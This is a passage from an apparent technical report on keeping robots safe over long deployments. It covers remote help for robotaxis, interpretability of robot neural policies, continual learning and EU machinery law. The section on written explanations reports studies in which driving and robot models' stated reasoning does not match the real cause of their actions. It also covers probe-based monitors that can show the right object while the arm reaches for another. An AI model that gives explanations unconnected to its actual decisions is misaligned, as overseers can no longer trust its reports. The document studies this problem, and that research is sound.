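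These figures give an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the agents were busy every minute, they could give each ride an average of only about 1.8 minutes of help. The true average must be lower, because some agents have to be free when a call comes in. It could be a few seconds or more than a minute, and the cars would be much more autonomous in the first case.

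In its reply letter, Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and 6 per cent by 2026. Better lane changes and obstacle avoidance probably reduced those interactions. But the figures are shares of an undisclosed total, so they do not show that the cars now need less help overall.

The people who help also get tired. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which would lower the theoretical limit of 30 robots per person to 26. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

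Remote staff can also be wrong. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a car that could reliably recognise bad advice would often not have needed to ask for help. His office's report cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

When only one vehicle needs attention, help can come quickly. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer in Austin, in contact with Waymo, took nearly a minute to switch a car to manual control and drive it into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, but an ambulance still had to find another route.

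### When many robots call at once

The queueing model assumes that robots get into trouble independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

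Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that these requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Agents took longer to respond, and some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

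SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times. The authority also reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge had overloaded the people responsible for handling its effects.

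Solving this with a larger team would have been expensive. If 800 cars each needed two minutes of help at the same moment, 70 agents would take more than 20 minutes to reach the last one, even if they ignored every other city. To answer them all within two minutes, Waymo would need about 400 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents who treated each car separately might not have been able to clear the jam.

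Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. They are similar to a failure detector with a low threshold, which causes little trouble until something triggers it in many cars at once. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them. This should help with the next power cut, but a flood or an earthquake might produce a different surge.

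Vehicles also need somewhere safe to wait in case nobody answers their call for help. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe without a response, for instance by pulling off the motorway. A hospital robot could likewise move clear of lifts and beds before it calls, since a power cut that stops the lifts may also disable the Wi-Fi it needs to call.

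## Can engineers see what a neural controller is doing?

A person who answers a robot's call for help can usually see what the robot did, but not why its network produced that movement. Straube and colleagues argue that making such systems transparent will require methods from other sciences, such as neuroscience. Neuroscientists record the activity of brain cells while an animal performs a task, and stimulate some cells to see whether its behaviour changes. Engineers can do both much more easily with a neural network because they can record every value, repeat a situation exactly and change one number at a time.

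Most of the methods come from research on language models. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues warn that findings from that field do not transfer trivially to robots, partly because robot models handle more kinds of input and output.

### Changing the activity

Steering means changing a network's internal activity while it runs to see whether its behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method for steering this type of model. The researchers began with OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters. Each layer adds up thousands of fixed lists of numbers, weighted according to the current input. The lists have the same format as the network's final internal state, so the researchers could calculate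 which words each list would make more likely. For some lists, these were words such as "fast" or "slow", although the finished model outputs only movements.

The researchers chose 10 or 20 lists with a common theme, fixed their strength and let a simulated robot continue. Across ten LIBERO tasks, the robot's hand moved about 28 per cent further on average with the "fast" lists than with the "slow" ones.

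They also tried a related model, π0-FAST, on a real UR5 arm that carried a toy penguin to a basket. The "low" lists produced the lowest paths in ten trials, but the "high" lists made little difference. Similarly, the "slow" lists had an effect but the "fast" lists did not. In the speed test the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, so this is evidence that steering changed the network's output, not that the robot moved more slowly. Randomly chosen lists had little effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have produced the same results.

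### Reading the activity

Probing leaves the policy unchanged. Researchers record its internal activity, note some fact about the scene at each moment, and train a simple classifier to estimate the fact from the activity:

estimate = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activity values in one layer, and w and b are the weights and the constant learned in training. Probes need so little computation that *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses them as run-time monitors for π0.5.

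In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues trained probes on all 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA while a simulated arm put a bowl on a plate. The probes estimated facts such as whether the bowl was on the plate and whether the gripper held it, with over 90 per cent accuracy in most layers. A conventional reasoning program received these estimates and could use them to detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in a drawer.

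The accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The researchers excluded only facts that were true in less than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the frames. For a fact true in 5 per cent of frames, a probe that always output "no" would be 95 per cent accurate. The experiment also doesn't show whether the probes work when the robot is failing, because all 50 recorded runs were successful.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the policy uses it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took scenes where a robot had learned to handle one object and asked for another that was visible and within reach. Probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from the activity of π0.5 and of GR00T N1.7, a model from Nvidia. But a real robot controlled by π0.5 completed the task with the requested object in only 5.8 per cent of trials,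 and with the object it had learned to handle in 74.2 per cent. For GR00T the figures were 3.3 and 90.8 per cent.

The probes' task was easy because they used the part of the network that processes the words of the instruction. Still, a monitor based on them would have displayed the right object while the arm reached for the wrong one.

### Splitting the activity into features

A probe can estimate only what somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second, smaller network that describes the policy's activity as a sum of a few "features", each of which is a fixed pattern of values. Researchers need it because a policy represents more things than a layer has values, so each value mixes several of them. Training typically minimises

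loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature strengths

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. Suppose a layer has two values, currently 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features: "near the cup" (1, 0), "gripper closed" (0, 1) and "lifting" (0.6, 0.8). The first two features could rebuild the activity at strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. "Lifting" alone could rebuild it at strength 5. Both descriptions are exact, so training favours the second. The names come afterwards, from checking what the robot was doing whenever a feature was active.

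Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, examined 120 randomly chosen features from π0.5 and OpenVLA and could interpret 95 of them. One was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. When the researchers turned this feature up in three simulated tasks, the arm hovered over the object and never picked it up. Another feature was active while the robot carried an object to its destination. Turning it up made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way.

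But most features were specific to a few training episodes. An automatic classifier, trained on 30 hand-labelled features, rated between 89 and 99.6 per cent of them as memorised, depending on the model and its training data. Many features with a clear meaning also had little or no predictable effect when the researchers steered them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues mathematically that in an ideal model, probing a quantity leads directly to a way of steering it, but the models engineers have are evidently not ideal.

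Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute the finding about memorised features. They blame the earlier method for averaging activity over a whole camera frame and its instruction before splitting it into features. Their autoencoder handles each image patch, word and planned action separately, and a feature keeps its name only if the name is right at least 90 per cent of the time in new episodes. In OpenVLA, fixing one such feature at a high value worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent.

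In π0.5 the same procedure moved the arm along the right line but in the wrong direction. Turning up the feature for one direction cut the share of movements in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions and maintain that the feature's name is still correct. They may be right, but an engineer who used the feature to steer the arm would have sent it the wrong way.

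### Replaying one task during another

A much larger intervention replaces the activity of whole layers. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the activity in two late layers of a policy during one task and wrote it into the same layers during another. In simulation, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, regardless of what its cameras showed. The rate was only 52 per cent for SmolVLA and 57 per cent for GR00T N1.5, so a result from one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

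On a real UR10e arm with π0.5, the replay made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The robot never did the task in 49 trials without the replay. With the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its hand on nothing.

Grant and colleagues think this explains why such policies fail when objects move slightly, but the experiment doesn't fully support that. It shows that the replaced layers encode a position rather than an object, but not that the whole policy ignores where objects are. Those layers are close to the network's output, where one would expect something like finished motor commands, and without the replay the arm did go to the moved object.

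In their tests of sparse autoencoders, one type reproduced over 95 per cent of the variation in π0.5's activity, but replacing the original activity with the reproduction cut the success rate from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. The small part that the autoencoder lost was evidently essential. Removing a single feature often had no effect, probably because several features carry the same information. An engineer who switches off a feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that it was irrelevant.

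### Explanations in words

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not match the actual cause of the action. A hospital robot might display "I am waiting because a bed is coming" when it

 actually stopped because of a shadow. Most readers would accept this explanation, but it wouldn't help an engineer fix the fault.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions by changing the text and watching what the model does. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) did this with four driving models. Changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted incompatible reasoning for the same scene, such as reasons to make an emergency stop and reasons to accelerate hard. The planned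 paths were nearly identical as long as the models had camera images or the car's recent motion, and the paper calls the reasoning "functionally decorative".

*Fast ECoT* (2025) tested robot-arm models by cutting their written reasoning short and requiring an action immediately. The more this action differed from the one the model chose after its full reasoning, the more the reasoning mattered. The difference was notably small when the models wrote no reasoning at all, probably because their developers had started from OpenVLA, which acts without writing any reasoning.

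Better training may help. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model, found that explanations in training data often just described the scene or cited events that had not happened yet. Its own dataset ties each driving decision to causes visible beforehand. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that fitted its observations and followed from step to step, which made it 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations in a synthetic test. But reasoning can be accurate and coherent without having caused the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes the more modest safeguard of checking at run time whether the robot's actions will have the result its written plan describes. This could catch a mismatch between plan and action even if nobody knows the cause.

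### Uses over years of service

Diagnosing failures is the most obvious use. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, the policy may have got the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too early, and the video looks the same either way. Ahmed and colleagues try to tell these cases apart by recording which features were active and having a language model turn the record into a short note. The notes had the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA in simulation and 3 of 8 with π0.5 on a real arm. In simulation, a simple mechanical rule applied to the same records did about as well. The notes are too unreliable to decide what to repair, though they could suggest where to look first.

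Engineers might also want to know whether an update has changed the reasons for a behaviour that looks the same as before. Jiang and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to particular tasks. Probes worked almost perfectly on both versions, so they would not have revealed a difference. But when the researchers used one shared set of components to describe the activity in both versions, they found that after fine-tuning it depended more on the scene and less on the requested object. They do not claim that this caused the robots to pick up the wrong things, but an engineer would want to investigate such a change before releasing an update.

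A shared set of named features matters when engineers compare versions of a controller. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same OpenVLA model from different random starting points, the two shared only 81 to 83 per cent of their named features. If a company trained a new autoencoder after every update, nearly a fifth of the names could change even if the policy had not. Keeping the old autoencoder is also a problem, because Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of an internal pattern can shift between models and tasks. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses autoencoders to compare different robot models, on the grounds that probes alone provide no reusable basis for comparison.

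Investigating an accident requires the right data. OpenVLA's 33 hidden layers have 4,096 values each. At two bytes per value and five decisions a second, recording them for just one word or image patch per decision would fill about 39 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift. A robot would need much less storage to save the camera images, the instruction, the joint positions, the exact version of the network and any random numbers it used. Investigators could then recompute the activity for the seconds before the accident. They could also erase a shadow from an image and see whether the network still produced the same command. This would be evidence of whether the shadow caused that command, but not of how the rest of the accident would have unfolded without it, because a different movement would have changed the images that followed.

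### The case for logs, tests and outside limits

The same stored data would be valuable even if nobody looked inside the network, which is a good reason to fund logging first. The faults that most often stopped TritonBot and the inspection robot at the fusion reactor were in ordinary software, where probing a neural network would not have found them. A robot with a learned policy still runs plenty of such software.

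Behavioural tests can also be quicker than internal analysis. Jiang and colleagues asked their robots for a different object and found, without using a probe, that the robots picked up the wrong one. If π0.5 obeys such a request 5.8 per cent of the time, it has about a one in 5,000 chance of passing three independent tests in a row. And a guard that limits speed or force protects people whatever the reason for a bad command.

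Research on language models gives another reason for scepticism. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns that features can score well even in an untrained network. Ahmed and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their procedure on an untrained copy of OpenVLA, where it produced no valid names. Researchers also still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are the best tool for steering, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends them against simpler methods.

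Tests cover only what somebody thinks of trying, and a robot in service for years will meet situations that nobody tried. Internal analysis can suggest new tests. For example, if a policy's activity depends mostly on the scene, engineers should test it by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. For now, internal analysis is therefore more useful to a policy's developers than to a hospital that operates the robot, which would gain more from good logs and a reliable guard. A direct comparison could change that judgement, but none of these teams tested whether engineers who can look inside a network find faults faster than those who have only logs and tests.

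## Can a robot keep learning after its safety has been checked?

A safety check applies to the robot as it was when engineers tested it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, writes in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that certification assumes a system will never change. A system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so its certificate becomes invalid once it has learned something. Winfield calls this a very good reason why aircraft autopilots don't learn.

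Winfield considered the problem hard but not intractable. He was more pessimistic about neural networks, whose decisions he thought nobody could trace. Researchers can now trace them to some extent, but not well enough to confirm that a retrained network is still safe. Developers therefore have to decide what a robot may learn, when the changes take effect and who checks them first.

### Learning the routines of a building

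A robot that stops learning after its initial training depends on that training data, which may have large gaps. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Long-term Autonomy* that COCO, a widely used collection of 328,000 pictures, contains just one foggy scene. They argue that no fixed model can fully adapt to a changing environment. In offline learning, developers train the model before the robot starts work and don't change it during operation. In online learning, the robot updates the model by itself during operation and uses the result immediately. Incremental learning also adds new data over time, but the updates need not be immediate, and people can intervene.

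The STRANDS robots, which ran for up to 28 days at a time, learned much of what they knew by keeping records. Each time a robot drove between two places on its map, it logged whether it succeeded and how long it took. The software used these logs to estimate each stretch's chance of success and travel time at different hours. For example, a short corridor might take 40 seconds and a detour 60, with a failure adding two minutes. If the robot gets through the corridor 95 per cent of the time at nine o'clock, the expected time is 46 seconds. If it gets through only 60 per cent of the time at noon, the expected time rises to 88 seconds, and a detour that works 98 per cent of the time is faster.

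In the care facility, the robot learned when and where people were likely to use its information screen. It had to divide its time between places where people had used the screen before and places it knew little about. The number of interactions per day rose during the deployment, but Hawes and colleagues had no control group, so the rise may have come from people getting used to the robot.

The office robot recorded 42,850 walking routes and sorted a selection of them into typical patterns every night. It then tried to recognise a pattern from the first fifth of a walk. It recognised 24 per cent of the walks correctly with one week of data and 48 per cent with five weeks, but the share of its predictions that were right fell from 72 to 63 per cent. The number of patterns also grew from nine to 14, so the task changed somewhat.

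This kind of learning is fairly easy to reconcile with a safety check. The planner could choose only among routes people had put on the map and could not plan through areas they had marked as forbidden. A wrong estimate might make the robot late, but it would not change how the robot braked.

Learning to recognise people is riskier, because a mistake could affect whether the robot stops for someone. It also requires labelled examples, and an unattended robot has nobody to label them. Yan and colleagues describe a robot that uses a fixed detector to train a new one for a different sensor. When several detectors respond to the same object, the software combines their probabilities by multiplying the odds:

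odds = P ÷ (1 − P)
combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂

If one detector gives an 80 per cent probability that an object is a person (odds of 4) and another gives 70 per cent (odds of 2.33), multiplying the odds gives 9.33, or a probability of 90 per cent. This assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. If a coat on a stand fools both, the robot will label it as a person with 90 per cent confidence and train the new detector on the error. The robot still keeps the abilities it started with, because the other detector is fixed.

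Maps raise a similar problem. Kunze and colleagues warn that deleting old information is risky because a change may be temporary. If a hospital stores beds in a corridor for a week, a robot that overwrites its map will have to relearn the empty corridor when the beds are gone. Some systems therefore keep several maps of the same place and use whichever best matches the current sensor data.

### Adapting to damage

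A robot may also need to learn because its body has changed. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a way to recover from damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot was damaged, a computer simulated it intact and searched for thousands of different ways to walk. The computer stored the best version of each, along with its predicted speed.

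After an injury, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its actual speed. If the gait is slower than predicted, the software lowers its predictions for similar gaits and picks the remaining gait with the highest prediction. The search ends when a gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any other. The robot usually found a working gait in less than two minutes. The method worked for five kinds of leg damage, including a missing leg, and for a robot arm with joints broken in 14 ways.

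The robot learns quickly, but it only chooses from a list of gaits made before it goes into service. Engineers could inspect that list and remove any gait that swings a leg too far. But they would be checking how an intact robot walks, and a gait that passes might still tip over a robot with a missing leg. That risk may be worth taking on Mars, where the alternative is a rover that cannot move, but it is harder to justify in a hospital, where a damaged robot can usually wait for a technician.

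### Forgetting old skills

Retraining a neural network is a more drastic change, because the same parameters serve many skills. Training on a new task adjusts them to reduce errors on that task, regardless of the effect on other skills. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this on real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They taught π0.5 five tasks for one arm and, separately, five for two arms, such as stacking objects and folding clothes. Scores run from 0 to 100, with credit for partly completed tasks. The table shows the average score over all five tasks at the end of training.

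| How the model learned | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with old data mixed in | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Without old data, the one-armed robot scored 85 on the task it had learned last, 20 on the first and 0 on the second. A hospital that taught its robot a new errand every month this way could end up with a robot that was good at only the latest errand.

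Mixing in old data, a technique called experience replay, removed the problem. With the same amount of computation, it even outperformed training on all the tasks at once. Zhu and colleagues think the tasks interfere with one another when a model learns them together.

### Do large pretrained models forget less?

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two large models, π0 and GR00T N1.5, with smaller networks without earlier training. All learned series of simulated LIBERO tasks while replaying stored data from earlier tasks. With 20 per cent of the old data stored, π0 improved slightly on its earlier tasks and GR00T lost about three percentage points on average, while the small networks lost 13 to 25. With 2 per cent stored, the large models lost 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50.

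The large models are therefore more resistant to forgetting, but only with replay. Without it, they lost 56 to 76 points on the two sets of tasks tested. Zhu and colleagues report that forgetting is worse on real robots than in simulation, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. The losses on real robots, 69 and 81 points, were measured after the last task, whereas the simulated losses are averages over the whole training sequence, including stages when the robot had less time to forget.

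Zhu and colleagues raise two stronger objections to the simulated results. A pretrained model may have seen the benchmark's tasks before, so it could be drawing on its earlier training rather than retaining new skills. Some earlier studies also used data from the whole sequence of tasks to set the scale of the robot's movements. A robot in service cannot do this because it has no data on future tasks.

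A forgotten skill may still be partly present in the network. In the simulated tests, a few more steps of training on an old task restored performance. That makes repair easier, but somebody first has to notice that the robot has lost the skill.

### Replay, limits on change and add-on modules

Replay needs little storage. Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 demonstrations take up 35 gigabytes, and keeping only 2 per cent of them was enough to prevent a net loss of skill. For the five one-armed tasks, that would be 50 demonstrations, or ten per task. How often training uses the old data matters too. When only 5 per cent of training batches came from storage, the model lost 21 points on earlier tasks.

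A small random sample can easily miss rare events. If one demonstration in 500 shows the robot waiting for a wheelchair, a sample of 50 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Developers should therefore choose safety-related examples deliberately. In a hospital, they would also need permission to keep images of patients.

Developers can instead limit how much training changes the network. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

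loss = error on the new task + λ × sum of (importance × change²) over all parameters

A larger λ protects old skills better but makes new ones harder to learn. EWC needs no old data during later training, which would suit a hospital, but it hardly worked for the large models. In the simulated tests, models trained with EWC lost 54 to 77 points, about as many as those trained without protection, possibly because the penalty treats each parameter separately, while a skill depends on many parameters together.

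A third approach leaves the original network untouched and trains a small add-on module, or adapter, for each new task. In a common design, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights:

W_new = W + B × A

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million weights. If B and A are 16 numbers wide, together they have 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the old network exactly. But the robot must select the right adapter for each task, and a robot that learned a new task every month would have 60 adapters after five years. Zhu and colleagues mention such a system for cases where old data is unavailable, but their experiments tested replay.

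### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained standard networks on very long sequences of tasks. The networks learned early tasks well, but gradually got worse until they learned no better than a much simpler network. This happened partly because many units stopped responding to any input, so further training could hardly change them. Resetting a small number of little-used units during training kept the networks able to learn.

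Replaying old data is designed to preserve what a network knows, not to keep it able to learn new tasks. Even so, Zhu and colleagues found no sign that models lost this ability over five tasks. With replay, models scored about ten points higher on later tasks than models trained on those tasks alone. But a robot updated monthly for years might learn far more than five tasks, and nobody has yet trained a large robot model on that many, one after another.

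### π*0.6: practice with human corrections

Copying human demonstrations has a limit, because the robot rarely becomes faster or more reliable than the people who recorded them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence's robots improve through practice. The method, called RECAP, works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control when something goes wrong.
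2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task is complete. Failed attempts count as extremely long ones.
4. The software uses these predictions to judge the robot's actions.
5. Developers train the policy on all the data, including the bad actions, with a label that tells the good ones from the bad.

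The judgement in step 4 compares the progress made with the time taken. Leaving out a scaling step,

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the second network predicts 1,000 remaining steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second. One second later it predicts 900. The advantage is 1,000 − 900 − 50 = 50, so the robot has progressed faster than expected. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the prediction had risen to 1,200, the advantage would have been −250.

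If the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, the action gets the label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it gets "Advantage: negative". The policy receives this label as part of its input, so it learns what both kinds of action look like. When the robot works, the software supplies the positive label, and the policy outputs movements like those labeled positive in training. Human corrections are always labeled positive. This assumes that the operators correct the robot well, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts are inconsistent.

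After practice, the model successfully made espresso and folded varied laundry more than twice as many times per hour as the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task, and its failure rate was roughly half as high. Its success rate was above 90 per cent for every task except the varied laundry.

The rounds were fairly small. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections, and hourly output rose by 50 per cent. In another test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up, and the robots started from a position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, they succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging for anyone who needs to fix a specific fault in a robot in service.

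The robots took longer to improve at assembling boxes. Each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Releasing the first update automatically would have made a company's robots slower.

Robots trained in this way made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs are long for a learned policy but far short of weeks or months. If every double espresso took the full 200 seconds allowed and 90 per cent succeeded, a 13-hour run would include 234 attempts and about 23 failures. A robotics company that uses these models to pack orders writes on Physical Intelligence's website that each generation has been clearly more reliable. It also mentions less fatigue for its "remote intervention team", so people still help.

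Each round starts from the original pretrained model rather than the latest version. Amin and colleagues found that this prevented the model from drifting over several rounds. It should also limit forgetting and loss of plasticity, because no network accumulates years of separate updates. But training takes longer as data builds up. If a robot adds 1,000 attempts a month and is updated monthly, its sixtieth update will use 60,000 attempts.

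RECAP is closer to incremental learning than to online learning. The robots collect a batch of data, developers retrain the model, and people label attempts and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues list this dependence on people as a limitation and want to develop a version that updates while the robot works. The pause between rounds is an advantage for safety because engineers can test a fixed model.

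Safety checks would need to test for more than success, because RECAP rewards speed. The gain in output may come partly from fewer hesitations and partly from faster movements. An arm that moves 40 per cent faster hits a person with about twice the energy. A near miss counts against the policy only if the people who label the attempts notice it and treat it as a failure. A guard that limits speed and force should therefore remain outside the part that learns.

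Physical Intelligence has since introduced π0.7. According to Claru's company blog, it could transfer skills such as pouring from one-armed to two-armed robots, with a success rate of about 60 per cent. This would reduce how much each new robot has to learn from scratch, but it doesn't show that a robot can improve safely while in service.

### Releasing a new version

The simplest answer to Winfield's dilemma is to let the robot collect experience while its policy stays frozen. Developers train a copy elsewhere, test it and release it as a new fixed version. The robot improves only with each release, so engineers can check every version before it is used. The disadvantage is the delay. If the robot makes a certain mistake three times a day and updates come monthly, it will repeat that mistake about 90 times before the correction arrives.

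A version has to include more than the network's parameters. The network usually outputs numbers on a standard scale, which other software converts into joint movements. With a joint range of 40 degrees, for example, an output of 0.5 turns the joint 20 degrees. If a new scaling file sets the range to 50 degrees, the same output turns it 25 degrees. Developers should therefore freeze the network, scaling values, camera calibration and surrounding code together, and record which robot runs which combination.

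Regression tests check whether a new version can still do what the old one did. The STRANDS team used a server to test its software automatically on recorded data and in simulation, but a learned policy also needs trials on real robots. Results for each task matter more than the average. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on five one-armed tasks together, it averaged 82.6 but scored only 33.3 on one of them. If that task were stopping at a closed fire door, a good average would not make the robot safe. Rare failures make it difficult to decide how many trials each version needs.

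A silent trial shows how the new version responds to real conditions while the old version still drives the robot. The new version receives the same sensor data, and the software records what it would have done. At ten decisions a second, a robot makes 360,000 decisions in a ten-hour day. If the versions disagree on 0.1 per cent of them, engineers have 360 cases a day to sort through, which is manageable if software groups similar ones.

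Silent trials work well for perception, since engineers can check whether each version detected the person in an image, but less well for movement. If the old version steers right around a bed and the new one would have gone left, the next image shows the view from the right. Engineers can't tell from the trial what would have happened on the left, including whether the new version would have got stuck.

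After these tests, a company can release the version to a few robots first. Suppose each of a fleet's 200 robots works 70 hours a week, and the new version has a serious fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours on average. The fault has only a 13 per cent chance of appearing within a week if two robots run the new version, and a 75 per cent chance if 20 do. If the whole fleet ran it, the fault would occur about 14 times a week. A gradual release therefore limits the damage even when it doesn't reveal the fault in time. The early group should include some worn robots, because a version that works on new ones may not work on them.

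Finally, the company needs a way to undo an update. Each robot can keep the previous version on board and return to it at the charger if failures or interventions rise above a limit. This works only if the old version is still compatible with the rest of the robot. If a technician has since recalibrated the cameras or replaced the gripper, the old policy may no longer work properly. The new version may also have saved its data in a format the old one cannot read. Developers should test undoing an update as well as installing it, preferably before a robot in service needs to return to the old version.

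Some changes cannot wait for this process. A robot on a wet floor, for example, has to slow down immediately. Engineers can allow such adjustments if they set the limits in advance, such as by letting the robot reduce its top speed by itself but never raise it above the tested value. A more ambitious version is a self-adaptation loop that simulates a change before making it.

### What European law requires

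The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), similarly permits machines that learn but requires limits on what learning can change. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

Additional requirements apply to the control systems of machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy:

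- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

It is much easier to define the task of a robot that carries blood samples between two floors than that of a humanoid whose maker advertises that it can learn almost anything. One year is also a short time to keep records for a robot with a long working life. If a fault develops over 18 months, the manufacturer could already have deleted the records from when the robot was working properly.

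For safety software, the machine must also keep for five years a log of each version uploaded after sale. It must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of changes to its software. A manufacturer that already freezes and records its versions would have much of this information.

The regulation has separate rules for changes made by people. A physical or digital change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also make new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including a new conformity assessment (the procedure for showing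 that a machine meets the legal requirements).

Suppose a hospital retrains its delivery robot to pull heavy trolleys, which the maker never planned, and the robot now needs stabilisers to keep it from tipping over. The hospital would probably count as the manufacturer. It probably would not if it only made the robot drive somewhat faster and the existing guards were still sufficient, even if the risk increased slightly. An update that the maker planned from the start does not make the hospital the manufacturer either, though the robot must still meet the safety requirements. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to describe future learning in the original assessment, but the description is useful only if it is precise enough for someone to check.

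The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of product that a third party must assess, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A network that detects people and triggers the brakes could fall into this category, but one that only chooses how a robot behind a conventional guard grips a box probably would not. The rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety system.

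However, the regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a machine that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it also covers a network that learned in the factory and has been frozen since. For many robots, the answer could decide whether they need an outside assessment.

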